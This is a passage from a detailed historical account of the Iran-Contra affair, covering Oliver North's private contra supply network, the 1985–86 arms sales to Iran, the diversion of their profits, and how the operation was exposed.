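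The largest gift after the Saudi money never reached the contras. In June 1986 the State Department planned to ask the Sultan of Brunei for $10 million. North gave Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary of state in charge of Latin American policy, the number of one of the Enterprise's Swiss accounts. North's secretary, Fawn Hall, had apparently miscopied the number, and the money went to the wrong account. In an ordinary government transfer, the sender and recipient could have checked the account details with each other, but the Sultan's officials had only the number the Americans gave them.

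North also worked with Carl "Spitz" Channell, the president of a tax-exempt organisation called the National Endowment for the Preservation of Liberty, to raise money from wealthy Americans. North briefed groups of possible donors at the White House and the office building next door, and met some of them privately. Before some private meetings, Channell or his assistant told North how much they planned to ask for. North would describe a particular piece of military equipment the contras needed and its price. He knew the fundraisers would ask the donor to pay for it as soon as the meeting ended.

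North thanked donors on official NSC stationery. Some heard that a large enough gift would get them a private meeting and a photograph with Reagan, and North and Channell arranged several such meetings.

Channell's organisation and North raised about $6.3 million between June 1985 and November 1986. Only $3.3 million went to Calero and the Enterprise for the contras' expenses. North had about $1.7 million sent through Richard Miller's public relations firm, then through corporate accounts in the Cayman Islands, and on to Switzerland to hide where the money came from.

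Buying weapons is not a charitable purpose under American tax law, so donors could not legally deduct these gifts. Channell and Miller later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit tax fraud and named North as a co-conspirator, according to the Independent Counsel. Whenever a donor took the deduction, the Treasury lost revenue, so taxpayers helped pay for weapons that Congress had refused to fund.

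### A private air service

Secord hired Richard Gadd to manage the air operation. Gadd was a retired Air Force officer whose private business already provided air support to the Pentagon. In December 1985 North told Secord to set up a $150,000 operating fund for Gadd, and the Enterprise sent an initial $100,000. Robert Dutton later replaced Gadd.

The two managers reported to Secord but spoke to North often, sometimes every day, and he gave them orders about particular flights. North also approved large purchases, including more than $200,000 of spare parts and a fourth military aircraft for $250,000. His control over flights and spending supports the description in *Iran-Contra Affair* of the Enterprise as a nominally private organisation that functioned as "a secret arm of the NSC staff".

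By the summer of 1986 the operation had more than 20 full-time employees, with combined salaries of over $60,000 a month. Most worked through Corporate Air Services, a Pennsylvania company that managed operations on the ground and received its money from the Enterprise. A Panamanian company, Amalgamated Commercial Enterprises (ACE), added another layer of concealment. The congressional committees wrote that Gadd formed ACE to hold title to the aircraft and owned it equally with Southern Air Transport, a Miami air-charter company. The Independent Counsel found that Southern Air had set it up at Gadd's request as a cut-out for billing.

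ACE received about $1.54 million from the Enterprise and used it to buy three aircraft, pay Corporate Air Services and cover some of Southern Air's costs. Someone who looked up a plane's owner would find a company in Panama, and would need the company's bank records to connect it with Switzerland.

ACE's lack of a business history became a problem when Gadd tried to buy three surplus C-123 cargo planes from Venezuela's air force. The officer in charge of the sale wanted some sign that the American government approved. North asked an NSC colleague to vouch for ACE and drafted talking points that described it as "a reputable business organization" and the planes' purpose as humanitarian aid. The Venezuelans still refused. Even if they had agreed, the sale would have depended on a White House endorsement, and ACE existed to hide that connection.

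Gadd then found aircraft elsewhere. Between January and August 1986, the operation bought four military planes for about $1.8 million. It chose older models, which were in poor condition, because North said money was limited. In April, contra leaders complained about the planes and asked for money to buy their own. North replied that the planes had been donated and no money was available. Yet two months earlier, Secord and Hakim had each taken $165,000 from the Enterprise's funds, hours before the first payment for American missiles arrived from the Iranian side.

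### Ilopango and Santa Elena

The main base was Ilopango, a military airfield in El Salvador. North needed permission to use it, so on 20 September 1985 he wrote to Felix Rodriguez, a former CIA operative who was helping the Salvadoran air force fight guerrillas. Rodriguez was friendly with General Juan Rafael Bustillo, the base's commander. Investigators later obtained a copy of the letter, in which North asked Rodriguez not to tell a particular CIA official about the plan and added, "AFTER READING THIS LETTER PLEASE DESTROY IT." Bustillo gave permission, and the operation kept planes at the base and rented four houses in the city for its employees.

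Some American officials in the region knew a good deal about the resupply operation. The military group at the US embassy in El Salvador helped supervise the work at Ilopango. North's notebooks record a meeting on 10 September 1985 with Colonel James Steele, who commanded an American military group in the region, and Donald Gregg, Vice President George Bush's national security adviser. North listed setting up logistical support at the base as one of the topics. Gregg testified that he did not learn of the resupply operation until the summer of 1986. The list doesn't prove that the three men discussed the subject, but it is a reason to treat Gregg's account with caution.

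Secord wanted an emergency airstrip for the southern front, and North suggested Santa Elena, in the northwest corner of Costa Rica. In August 1985 North flew to Costa Rica to meet Fernandez and Lewis Tambs, the new American ambassador. The New York Review of Books identifies Fernandez as the man the congressional report calls "Tomas Castillo". Tambs had already agreed to help the southern front without consulting the secretary of state. He and Fernandez used their official positions to win senior Costa Rican officials' support for the airstrip.

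Owen photographed the site, and William Haskell, a former Marine colleague of North's, used the name Olmstead to negotiate for the land. Secord paid more than $190,000 for local contractors and guards.

Fernandez told the head of the CIA's Central American task force about the project in 1985. The task force chief said he was pleased but emphasized that neither the CIA nor the Defense Department could become involved "directly or indirectly". His reply closely followed the wording of the Boland Amendment. He knew that the law prevented his agency from helping, yet Fernandez, a CIA station chief, continued to help. According to the Independent Counsel, Fernandez made false statements about the airstrip's origin in early 1987 to investigators from the Tower Commission and the CIA's inspector general.

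The operation also took advantage of the humanitarian aid that Congress had approved. North had helped Gadd get a State Department contract to deliver the aid, and Gadd used planes from Southern Air Transport. In April 1986, after one of these planes delivered humanitarian supplies to Ilopango, North diverted it to drop weapons to fighters in the south. This violated Southern Air's contract and the legal limits on the aid. It was easy to arrange because the same contractor was flying both the authorised and the secret supplies.

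### Encrypted messages and false answers

North and his associates communicated through KL-43s, portable encryption devices that the National Security Agency supplied. Fernandez had one, as did Secord and the operation's staff at Ilopango. The devices made messages hard for foreign governments to read and also kept Fernandez's messages out of the CIA's ordinary channels, where his superiors could have seen them. Telephone records show that Fernandez called North more than 100 times between August 1985 and November 1986.

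In a June 1986 message, North told Fernandez that Quintero ought to be present during certain operations. Otherwise, mistakes could directly involve North and Fernandez in something that "should be deniable for both of us". The two men were using secure equipment supplied by the government to discuss how to avoid responsibility to it.

Poindexter replaced McFarlane in December 1985 and continued to hide the operation. In May 1986 he told North to invent a cover story, and North replied, "Done." North then had Dutton tell the employees in El Salvador that a new organisation called "B.C. Washington" had taken over. Only the name had changed, and the initials stood for "Benefactor Company".

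Press reports about North appeared in the summer of 1985, and Congress repeatedly asked about them. In July 1986 Poindexter told two committee chairmen that McFarlane's letters of the previous year were accurate. Members of the House intelligence committee then questioned North in person, and he denied his work for the contras. Congress had identified the right official and asked him directly, but still got a false answer. It could have subpoenaed bank records, but the useful ones were in Switzerland.

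The operation achieved little for most of the time it ran. Its crews made routine drops in northern Nicaragua, but they could not supply the south regularly until the late summer of 1986. By then both houses of Congress had voted to let the CIA resume military support.

### The *Erria*'s unwanted cargo

In July 1986 the Enterprise paid Defex and another dealer $3.1 million for a shipment of weapons for the contras. It sent the weapons from Portugal on its freighter, the *Erria*. As the ship approached Bermuda, Hakim had it slow down, and Clines then ordered it back to Europe. The partners apparently wanted to use it for an American and Israeli venture involving Iran.

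The *Erria* could not get permission to enter port in Portugal and eventually anchored off Spain for two weeks. According to the ship's Danish agent, Secord told Clines to sell the cargo or dump it at sea. The CIA then bought the weapons through a series of commercial companies for $2.1 million, including shipping and handling. After the intermediaries took their shares, the Enterprise received $1.2 million. CIA officials said they did not know who owned the cargo until they read about it in a newspaper in January 1987.

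The partners had therefore spent $3.1 million on the weapons and got $1.2 million back, a loss of $1.9 million. They still shared out more than $861,000 as profit. This was about 28 per cent of what they had paid, not far below their earlier mark-ups, so they may have taken their usual commission as if the sale had gone ahead.

Lake Resources held donations for the contras mixed with proceeds from selling American missiles. The Independent Counsel concluded that the partners who ran the company had taken money belonging to either the contras or the United States. He found no evidence that the weapons reached the contras.

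### Yellow Fruit

The *Erria* also features in an allegation about an earlier secret programme, Yellow Fruit. This Army unit operated in 1982 and 1983 behind a Virginia front company called Business Security International. According to Time's *The Secret Army*, its job was to check that other secret Army units were protecting their secrets. In 1983 two of its officers complained that their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Dale Duncan, was using fake receipts to cover nearly $90,000 in missing funds. The Army disbanded the unit that December, and a court-martial later sent Duncan to prison.

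The investigation spread to other units, and the Army found that it could not audit some of its own secret spending. Time's *Black Funds* describes a review of about $150 million spent on covert operations between 1981 and 1983. After four years, the Army still could not trace $11.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$11.5 Million in Army Spy Funds Missing*. Top commanders had ordered the routine destruction of accounting records, so auditors had to reconstruct the spending from bank documents and informal receipts. An Army judge who acquitted a sergeant of misspending said at the trial that the Army had chosen this system "to cut off the ability to find the money".

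The link to the contras is much weaker. In April 1987 CBS News reported that members of Yellow Fruit had opened a Swiss bank account, that someone had withdrawn $2.5 million from it in one day in 1985, and that $75,000 of this had paid for the *Erria* to carry weapons to the contras. Gerth (1987), in *PENTAGON LINKING SECRET ARMY UNIT TO CONTRA MONEY*, reported that the Pentagon had confirmed that the account existed, and that an official said North and Secord may have had access to it, a claim that came from William Golden, a former member of the unit.

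Within two weeks the story had lost most of its support. The Los Angeles Times' *Story of a Pentagon Secret Swiss Account Unverified* (1987) quoted a source familiar with the inquiry as saying there was "no evidence" of the account, and cited another who said that Golden had taken back some of his charges. Both sources were anonymous, as the Pentagon official had been. But the contras had paid $6.4 million for the shipment that the *Erria* carried in 1985, so Secord hardly needed Army money to charter the ship. The Army's failure to account for its secret funds is well established, but nobody has shown that Yellow Fruit's money reached the contras.

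### The offer to the CIA

In the summer of 1986 Congress was moving towards approving $100 million for the contras and letting the CIA supply them with weapons again. The secret operation set up to get round the ban would soon have no purpose, and North and Secord saw a chance to sell it to the CIA.

Dutton prepared a description of the operation and, at North's request, added a price list. He valued the assets at $4.089 million, including four cargo planes, a light aircraft, the Santa Elena airstrip and the land around it, spare parts and munitions. The document called Ilopango "Cincinnati" and the Costa Rican airstrip "The Plantation". Dutton suggested that the CIA could buy everything for somewhat less than its full value, or lease it for $311,500 a month plus extras. At that rate, the lease payments would have equaled the full value in just over 13 months.

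North was annoyed that the CIA did not want the operation. On 15 July he told Poindexter that it would be "ludicrous" to let it disappear because the agency feared being "tainted", and then have the CIA spend $8 million to $10 million replacing it. His point about cost was reasonable if the planes were any good. But if the CIA had taken over the operation, it would have had to explain to Congress where it had found a working air service with trained crews and a secret airstrip. Congress had already asked about this air service and been told it did not exist.

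Poindexter told North that he would raise the matter with Casey and had already told Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, that "the private effort should be phased out". Alan Fiers, head of the agency's Central American task force, advised against taking the assets. In October Nicaraguan forces shot down one of the planes, which ended any chance of a sale.

The CIA never bought the planes, so nobody had to decide who would keep the money. The planes had been paid for from Swiss accounts that mixed gifts for the contras with proceeds from the sale of American missiles. Gadd and Secord had argued earlier about who owned them, and North had decided that the Enterprise did.

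## Selling arms to Iran and keeping the proceeds, 1985–1986

The missile money in the Enterprise's Swiss accounts came from a policy that Reagan had approved. He allowed the sale of American weapons to Iran, hoping to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. He did not tell Congress, and his secretaries of state and defence objected. There is no comparable evidence that he approved the prices North charged the Iranians or the use of the profit for the contras.

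### An offer through Israel

In 1985 the United States was trying to stop all countries from selling arms to Iran, which was at war with Iraq. Kidnappers with ties to Iran had seized seven Americans in Lebanon, including William Buckley, the CIA's station chief in Beirut. On 18 June Reagan said in public that America would "never make concessions to terrorists".

That July, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra*, Israeli officials brought McFarlane a proposal from Manucher Ghorbanifar, an Iranian exile and arms broker. Ghorbanifar said that a group of Iranians who wanted better relations with the West could arrange the hostages' release in return for American TOW anti-tank missiles. The CIA had known Ghorbanifar for years and had warned other agencies in 1984 not to deal with him, because it thought he lied.

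Some officials also saw a strategic reason to talk to Iran. An intelligence estimate in May had warned of growing Soviet influence there and suggested relaxing the limits on arms sales. George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, opposed a draft directive based on this idea, and the White House dropped it. But Reagan cared most about the hostages. A committee report printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987) found that he had "a deep personal concern" for their welfare throughout the affair.

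In August Reagan agreed that Israel could sell Iran American-made missiles from its own stock and that the United States would replace them. The exact date is uncertain, but on 23 August he wrote in his diary that he had had some decisions to make and they "were easy to make". Israel delivered 96 TOWs on 20 August and another 408 on 14 September. McFarlane had asked for Buckley, who had been dead for at least two months. On 15 September the kidnappers released one hostage, the Reverend Benjamin Weir.

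### The November shipment and the retroactive finding

Israel next planned to send Iran 80 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles through a European country, which refused to let the plane land without a formal explanation from the United States. North sent Secord to sort out the problem and then asked Duane Clarridge, a senior CIA officer, for help. Clarridge arranged for an airline that the CIA secretly owned to carry the missiles, and it delivered 18 of them to Tehran on 24 November. The Iranians had expected missiles that could hit high-flying aircraft, but these could not. The missiles also had Star of David markings. The Iranians rejected them, and no hostages were released.

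Before the flight, Weinberger had called McFarlane to say that the transfer would be illegal if nobody notified Congress. McFarlane replied that Reagan had decided to go ahead through the Israelis. McFarlane had also told North to keep each Israeli order for replacement missiles below $14 million, because he believed the administration would have to report anything larger to Congress.

The CIA had now taken part in a covert action without a finding. John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, learned of the flight on 25 November and insisted on one. Stanley Sporkin, the CIA's general counsel, drafted the text, which appears in the Office of Independent Counsel's *William J. Casey*. It described an exchange of arms for hostages, directed the CIA not to brief Congress, and declared that "all prior actions" officials had taken in the effort were "hereby ratified".

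Poindexter testified that Reagan signed this finding on 5 December 1985 and that he himself destroyed it in November 1986. Reagan did not remember signing it but did not deny it, and investigators never found a signed copy. Poindexter was very probably telling the truth about the signing, because McMahon wrote in a memorandum on 7 December 1985 that the White House had notified the CIA of the signature two days earlier.

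The signature could not make the November flight lawful, because Hughes-Ryan required a finding before the CIA acted. A committee staff report, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims*, pointed out that retroactive approval would also weaken the president, because the CIA could present him with an operation that was "too late to be undone".

### The January finding

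Reagan's advisers were divided over whether to continue the sales. At a White House meeting on 7 December, Shultz and Weinberger argued against them on legal and policy grounds. McMahon doubted that the moderate Iranians existed. McFarlane, who had just resigned, met Ghorbanifar in London and afterward advised the United States to stop dealing with him. Casey thought Reagan would nevertheless "run the risk and take the heat in the future" if the sales freed the hostages.

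On 6 January 1986 Poindexter showed Reagan a draft finding, and Reagan signed it without realising it was a draft. The next day Reagan met his senior advisers to discuss a plan for Israel to sell Iran 4,000 TOWs. Weinberger noted in his diary that only he and Shultz opposed it. Weinberger argued that the plan violated the Arms Export Control Act. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, answered that the president could have the Defense Department transfer weapons to the CIA, which could then pass them to the Iranians.

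Meese's answer became the basis of the final plan. Israel could resell American weapons only if Congress was notified and the buyer was eligible, and Iran was ineligible because the United States listed it as a sponsor of terrorism. The Economy Act let one government agency sell to another at cost. The Defense Department would therefore sell the missiles to the CIA, and Secord would deliver them to Iran as the CIA's agent. North, Poindexter and Casey wanted Secord involved to give the government another layer of deniability.

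Reagan signed the revised finding on 17 January, apparently thinking it was essentially the Israeli plan he had discussed ten days earlier. The stated purposes of the sales were to bring about a more moderate government in Iran, to obtain intelligence, and to free the hostages and prevent further terrorism. Meese agreed that the administration could wait to notify Congress until the transactions were complete. The administration still had not notified Congress when the press exposed the sales in November.

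This finding gave the 1986 sales a much better legal basis than the 1985 shipments. A document in the Reagan Library records that Charles Cooper, the assistant attorney general, advised Meese on 12 November 1986 that the sales were lawful as long as there was a finding. Cooper did not learn until five days later that Israel had sent Iran arms before 17 January. Walsh (1993), in *Executive Summary, Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters*, wrote that the sales went against stated American policy and possibly violated arms-export controls.

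### What Reagan was told about Secord

North wrote the memorandum that Poindexter used to brief Reagan on 17 January. In it, North called the intermediary an "agent" of the CIA three times, according to the Independent Counsel, and did not mention him keeping any of the proceeds. Poindexter later claimed he had told Reagan that Secord was a private "middleman", but he wrote in a note at the time that he had briefed the president from North's memorandum.

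Reagan clearly approved the deliveries, personally authorising both February shipments of TOWs and, in the summer, a second load of HAWK parts. The evidence that he knew about the diversion is much weaker. In early April North wrote a paper that proposed spending $12 million of the proceeds on the contras, and on 7 April he told McFarlane that he had prepared a paper "for our boss" at Poindexter's request. This suggests that North expected Reagan to see it, but does not show that Reagan did. Poindexter testified that he had kept the diversion from Reagan.

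### One sale, step by step

For the sale of 1,000 TOWs in February 1986, the Defense Department first quoted $6,000 per missile. North told the CIA that this was too high, and the department later cut the price to $3,469, or about $3,700 with handling.

On 22 January North and Secord met Ghorbanifar in London, where Ghorbanifar offered $10,000 per missile and North accepted on behalf of the United States. The next day North briefed officials from the CIA and the Defense Department, but told them Secord would receive only $6,000 per missile. North was therefore negotiating both the price Iran's broker would pay and the price the government would get, and only his associates knew that the two differed.

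Iran would not pay before delivery and the Americans insisted on being paid first, so Adnan Khashoggi, a Saudi financier, lent Ghorbanifar the money. Between 7 and 18 February Khashoggi put $10 million into the Lake Resources account in Geneva. On 10 and 11 February the Enterprise transferred $3.7 million from that account to a CIA account, and the CIA bought the missiles from the Army. Southern Air Transport flew them to Israel, and an Israeli charter took them on to Iran in two loads of 500.

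Transport cost the Enterprise about $716,000. For each missile, the Iranian side paid $10,000, the United States received $3,700, and delivery cost about $716. The remaining $5,584 or so per missile, about $5.6 million over the whole sale, stayed in Switzerland.

Iran paid more than this, because Ghorbanifar added his own commission and owed Khashoggi 20 per cent on the loan. North and Secord had planned to sell another 3,000 missiles on the same terms, which would have brought the total surplus to about $22 million. But the kidnappers released nobody after the February deliveries, and the larger sale fell through.

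### The accounts for 1986

The Enterprise handled two more rounds of sales that year. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Independent Counsel.

| Sale | Received | Paid to the United States | Direct expenses | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: 1,000 TOWs to Iran | 10.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| May: HAWK parts to Iran and 508 TOWs to Israel | 16.7 | 6.5 | about 1.0 | 9.2 |
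| October: 500 TOWs to Iran | 3.6 | 2.0 | under 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Total for the year | 30.3 | 12.2 | about 2.1 | about 16 |

The yearly total for expenses is slightly higher than the sum for the three sales, so the surplus is $16 million or $16.2 million, depending on the figure used. Either way, the Enterprise kept more than half of what it received.

The Israeli missiles in the May sale replaced those Israel had sent to Iran in 1985. Israel had expected the mark-ups on Iran's purchases to pay for the replacements. North said the proceeds were lower than expected and would not cover the cost, and Israel paid $1.685 million itself. At the time, the Enterprise had a surplus of $5.6 million from the February sale.

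The Enterprise took in $47.6 million from the Iran and contra operations. It paid the CIA $12.2 million for weapons and spent $17.6 million on the contras, much of it from the contras' own payments and from donations. When Switzerland froze the accounts in December 1986, $7.8 million remained. The other roughly $10 million went to the Iran deliveries, payments to the partners and other projects. This breakdown is approximate because the frozen accounts included some of the partners' personal investment accounts.

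The contras received a fairly small part of the missile money. The Independent Counsel estimated their share by taking the $6.7 million that the Enterprise spent on them after the February sale and subtracting $3.1 million that donors had given for that purpose. He thought he could prove the difference, $3.6 million, at trial, but he believed the true figure was at least $1.1 million higher. Even $4.7 million would be less than a third of the surplus and well under half of the $12 million in North's April paper.

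Some of the rest went to Secord and Hakim, who ran the operation. In 1985 and 1986 each received about $2 million in direct benefits, including profits on arms for the contras. Secord also took more than $1 million in cash, and Hakim about $550,000. They put money into timber, a weapons company and a catfish business. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Albert Hakim*, they also paid for a $16,000 security system at North's home and set up a $200,000 investment account for his children's education. They feared that North's wife wanted him to leave the NSC staff, where he was very useful to them.

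The partners had mixed this money together, which made it easy to dispute where any particular payment came from. Secord told Congress that $350,000 set aside for private ventures came from profits on contra weapons, not from Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Use of Iran Funds for Arms Scheme Alleged*. Hakim gave the congressional committees a ledger that left out the partners' names. Walsh's investigators needed the Swiss bank records to check such claims. Secord, Hakim and Ghorbanifar fought the release of the records for a year, arguing that the Americans were investigating political offences, not crimes. Switzerland's highest court disagreed, and the investigators received 66 pounds of documents, as the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Turn Over Iran-Contra Records to U.S.* reported.

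### Whose money was it?

The Independent Counsel thought the surplus belonged to the government because, in his view, the Enterprise had never bought the missiles for itself. It did not take a dealer's risk of being unable to resell them, since the Iranian side paid in advance and the CIA was selling them for a particular delivery.

Secord also had no say over where the weapons went. In May 1986 McFarlane flew to Tehran with one pallet of HAWK parts while a second planeload waited. When the talks went badly, he sent the second plane back to Israel. Ghorbanifar had already paid Secord for its cargo, and Secord had paid the CIA. If Secord had owned the parts, he could have delivered them anyway, but they stayed in Israel until Reagan approved the delivery.

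On this view, Secord was entitled to a reasonable fee, agreed in advance with an official authorized to approve it, but nobody had set one. Sporkin had also told North that a finding must list every purpose of a covert action, but the January finding did not mention Nicaragua.

Secord said he did not see the payments to the contras as a diversion, because he was only moving money from one of his operations to another. He later went to the Swiss courts to claim the frozen money. Hakim described himself as a businessman who wanted a profit, and did not claim to be acting out of patriotism. In 1989 his company, Lake Resources, pleaded guilty to diverting $16.2 million from the government. Hakim agreed to take $1.7 million of the frozen money and give up his claim to the rest, but then refused to carry out the agreement.

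Secord's claim to own the proceeds has some basis, because the CIA received the full price it had asked for and officials had deliberately made him look like an independent dealer. But they meant that appearance for outsiders. North and Poindexter had described him to their own government as its agent, and it is hard to see how he could have owned the money from missiles he collected in that role.

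### Casey and the "off-the-shelf" entity

North gave several accounts of where the idea of the diversion came from. He told the congressional committees that in January 1986 Amiram Nir, an Israeli counter-terrorism official, first suggested using the profits for replacement missiles and joint operations, and that Ghorbanifar then suggested using them for the contras. The committees found evidence that North had the idea earlier. According to JTA's *Congressional Panel Finds Israel's Major Role in U.S. Arms Sales to Iran*, he told Israeli defence officials in December 1985 that the United States wanted to use profits from the sales to help finance the contras.

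The Enterprise already had a smaller surplus from an earlier shipment. Israel had paid it $1 million to transport the 80 HAWKs in November, and at least $800,000 was left after the single flight. Secord testified that North told him they could use it "for whatever purpose we wanted". North first suggested direct American sales, with Secord as the intermediary, on 9 December, three days after speaking to the Israelis about profits. So he probably had a surplus in mind when he helped design the plan that Reagan approved.

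North also testified that Casey wanted something more permanent, "an off-the-shelf, self-sustaining entity" that could carry out certain activities for the United States (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Wanted a Super-CIA Outside Government*). North said Secord had drawn up a plan showing how the companies could support operations elsewhere in the world.

Casey died on 6 May 1987, two months before North testified. In *Iran-Contra Affair*, the congressional committees suggested that Casey had guided the secret operation. Some support comes from Robert Earl, North's assistant, who testified that North had told him in May or June 1986 that Casey knew about the diversion and was impressed by it. That was well before North had a prosecution to worry about, although Earl was only repeating what North had said.

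Alan Fiers, who ran the CIA's Central American task force, described a meeting in late 1984 at which Casey told North not to operate in Central America. Afterwards, another senior CIA official told Fiers that the order had been for show. This is good evidence that Casey was willing to hide North's work, but it has no direct bearing on a permanent organisation.

The balance in the Swiss accounts also fits North's story. The partners had left millions of dollars unspent while the contras were complaining about their planes. In September 1986 North told Charles Allen, a CIA officer, that he might have to draw on "the reserve" to deal with Ghorbanifar. But the partners may have left the money unspent because they hoped to keep it.

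There are also strong reasons for doubt. The Office of Independent Counsel found no document showing that Casey knew of the diversion, and Casey denied knowing. When Meese questioned North in November 1986, North named only McFarlane, Poindexter and himself as the officials who knew. Apart from his remark to Earl, North did not implicate Casey until Casey was dead, when doing so could help his own defence. Poindexter had also told North in May 1986 not to discuss his operational role even with Casey, which would have been an odd instruction if Casey was in charge.

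Casey probably encouraged North and liked the idea of operations that did not depend on Congress. It is much less certain that he had a definite plan for a permanent organisation. But the Enterprise already had most of what such an organisation would need, including companies, aircraft, a ship and several million dollars that no legislature had appropriated.

### How the mark-ups hurt the hostage talks

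North was supposed to be using the missiles to win Iran's help in freeing the hostages, but every extra dollar he charged made the deal worse for Iran. A negotiator who cared only about the hostages might have lowered the price in return for a release, but that would have left less money for the Enterprise.

The HAWK parts caused the most trouble. The CIA charged about $4.3 million for them, plus handling. North and Earl had multiplied the CIA's prices by 3.7, and the Enterprise received $15 million. Ghorbanifar then asked Iran for $24 million. In June 1986 the Iranians got hold of an American price list on microfiche and complained that he had overcharged them by about 600 per cent. His price was about five and a half times the CIA's basic charge.

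Ghorbanifar blamed the Americans and said he had added only 41 per cent himself. (An increase from $15 million to $24 million is 60 per cent.) North told Allen to assure the Iranians that the price was right because the parts had been hard to find. He also asked the CIA to produce a false price list, and wanted George Cave, a retired CIA expert on Iran, to fabricate a letter justifying the prices. North was prepared to deceive the Iranians even after they had found him out, although he needed their trust.

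The hostage policy had serious problems even without the mark-ups. Ghorbanifar was unreliable, the missiles sent in November had been the wrong kind, and Casey had noted in December 1985 that trading with the kidnappers could encourage more kidnapping. The sales of 1985 and 1986 won the release of three hostages, but kidnappers seized two more Americans in September 1986. No one can say how many hostages would have gone free if North had charged the Iranians what the CIA charged him. But the overcharging gave Iran a good reason to distrust the United States, and the president had not chosen to take that risk.

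In the autumn the Americans replaced Ghorbanifar with another Iranian contact, the "second channel", but the conflict of interest continued. Hakim, a private businessman, negotiated with the Iranians over the hostages and proposed a nine-point plan for their release. He later told Congress that if relations between the two countries improved, he and Secord expected to get 3 per cent of an arms market worth $15 billion a year, or $450 million annually.

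Dropping Ghorbanifar left his debts unpaid. He had borrowed $15 million from Khashoggi for the HAWK parts and owed him $18 million with commission, but the Iranians refused to pay Ghorbanifar's price and he repaid only about $8 million. He suspected that the missing money was "going down south" to the contras. Allen told Casey in September that North would need at least $4 million to get rid of Ghorbanifar.

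Khashoggi then tried to recover the money himself. On 1 October he told Roy Furmark, a business associate who knew Casey, that Canadian investors might sue and expose the arms sales. Khashoggi later admitted this was a "ploy", and one of the investors said he had never threatened to sue. Furmark took the warning to Casey on 7 October. The Enterprise had about $8 million in Switzerland, enough to cover most of the debt.

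## How Iran-Contra was exposed, and what the courts did

When Roy Furmark took his warning to Casey in October 1986, reporters and members of Congress had been asking about North for more than a year. They had a fair idea of what he was doing but no document or witness from inside the operation, and the White House answered each inquiry with a false assurance.

### The warnings that failed

After McFarlane's denial of 5 September 1985, two more letters with similar false statements went out under his name, on 12 September and 7 October. According to the Independent Counsel, both were drafted with help from North, the man Congress was asking about.

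A federal prosecutor in Miami, Jeffrey Feldman, came close to exposing the operation in the spring of 1986. He was looking into claims that supporters of the contras were running guns and had plotted to kill Lewis Tambs, the American ambassador in Costa Rica. On 31 March he went there and laid out the allegations for Tambs and Joseph Fernandez, the CIA station chief, without knowing that both men were working with North. He showed Tambs a chart with North's name on it and thought Tambs looked shaken.

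Fernandez called North about the visit. A week later North's courier, Robert Owen, named the investigators in a memorandum to North and reported that Feldman was also interested in the unauthorised use of government money. The Independent Counsel's *Edwin Meese III*, the source for this account, found no direct evidence that Meese obstructed the Miami case.

### The plane

On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the Enterprise's C-123 cargo planes, which was carrying ammunition, uniforms and medicine to the contras. Three crew members died. The soldiers captured the fourth, an American named Eugene Hasenfus, who told them he worked for the CIA. Documents in the wreckage linked the plane to Southern Air Transport, which was also flying missiles for the Iran sales.

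The administration denied any connection with the plane. Clair George, the CIA's head of operations, and Alan Fiers lied to Congress about the government's part in the supply flights. Fiers later said they did it to "keep the spotlight off the White House", according to the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*.

The FBI and the Customs Service began investigating Southern Air. On 8 October North telephoned Oliver Revell, a senior FBI official. According to *Iran-Contra Affair*, North said he knew nothing about the lost plane, but that Southern Air was still flying arms to Iran and an investigation would expose those flights. Revell asked the Miami office for a briefing and opened a formal investigation two days later.

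North did better with Customs, whose inquiry was more dangerous. Customs had served a broad subpoena on Southern Air, whose records would have shown payments from the Enterprise's Swiss accounts for both the Iran and contra flights. In May a Southern Air crew returning from the Tehran mission had picked up weapons in Europe and flown them to Central America, and a single wire transfer had paid for both jobs. On 9 October North told William Rosenblatt, the assistant commissioner for enforcement, that the company's people were "good guys" who had done nothing illegal. Rosenblatt narrowed the inquiry to the plane and whether anyone had exported arms without a licence.

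Customs served another subpoena on 29 October, and North complained that its agents were endangering his attempt to get some hostages, whom he called "packages", out of Lebanon. Rosenblatt let the investigation continue. Poindexter meanwhile asked Meese to delay both inquiries, and on 30 October the Justice Department asked the FBI to suspend all non-urgent work on Southern Air for ten days. The FBI waited longer than that for permission to resume.

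These appeals worked as well as they did because they were partly true. Reagan had signed a finding authorising the Iran sales, so North could honestly tell a law enforcement official that an investigation threatened a presidential operation, and he used that claim to protect the unauthorised one.

On 17 October most of the Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee asked Meese to seek an independent counsel to investigate North, Casey and Poindexter. The Justice Department asked other agencies what information they had. The FBI sent nothing before a court panel appointed a counsel in December, and a Customs letter of 14 November left out North's calls.

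### Memoranda inside the CIA

Charles Allen, the CIA officer who followed the arms sales to Iran, already suspected that money was going to the contras. He told Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director, on 1 October and Casey on 7 October, and Casey asked him to put it in writing. In a long memorandum of 14 October, Allen gave the subject one sentence, writing that some of the profit had gone to "other projects" of the United States and Israel. Casey and Gates showed the memorandum to Poindexter the next day, and Casey suggested that he consult the White House counsel. Poindexter did not, because he did not trust the counsel.

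A later, much blunter memorandum reported Ghorbanifar's claim that much of the $15 million paid for the HAWK parts had been meant for Central America. Casey was supposed to sign the memorandum and send it to Poindexter, but Allen said it "fell into the wrong outbox", and nobody found it until 25 November.

North testified that after Furmark's visit, Casey told him the whole thing was unravelling and that he should clean up. North said he then began shredding documents "in earnest". His testimony is the only evidence for the conversation, but there is no doubt that documents were destroyed that autumn.

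### The magazine and the false account

On 3 November 1986 the Lebanese magazine *Ash-Shiraa* reported that the United States had been selling arms to Iran. The administration could defend the 1986 sales by citing the January finding. Its defence of the 1985 shipments was much weaker, and the November 1985 HAWK flight was the hardest to defend because the CIA had taken part. Officials then put together a false account, mostly about the 1985 shipments.

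At a White House meeting on 10 November, Poindexter told Reagan and his senior advisers that the government had found out in 1986 about Israel's shipments, after discovering a warehouse of American-made arms in Portugal. The Independent Counsel judged that nearly everyone there, including Reagan, knew this was untrue, and that nobody said so. Two days later Poindexter repeated the story to congressional leaders.

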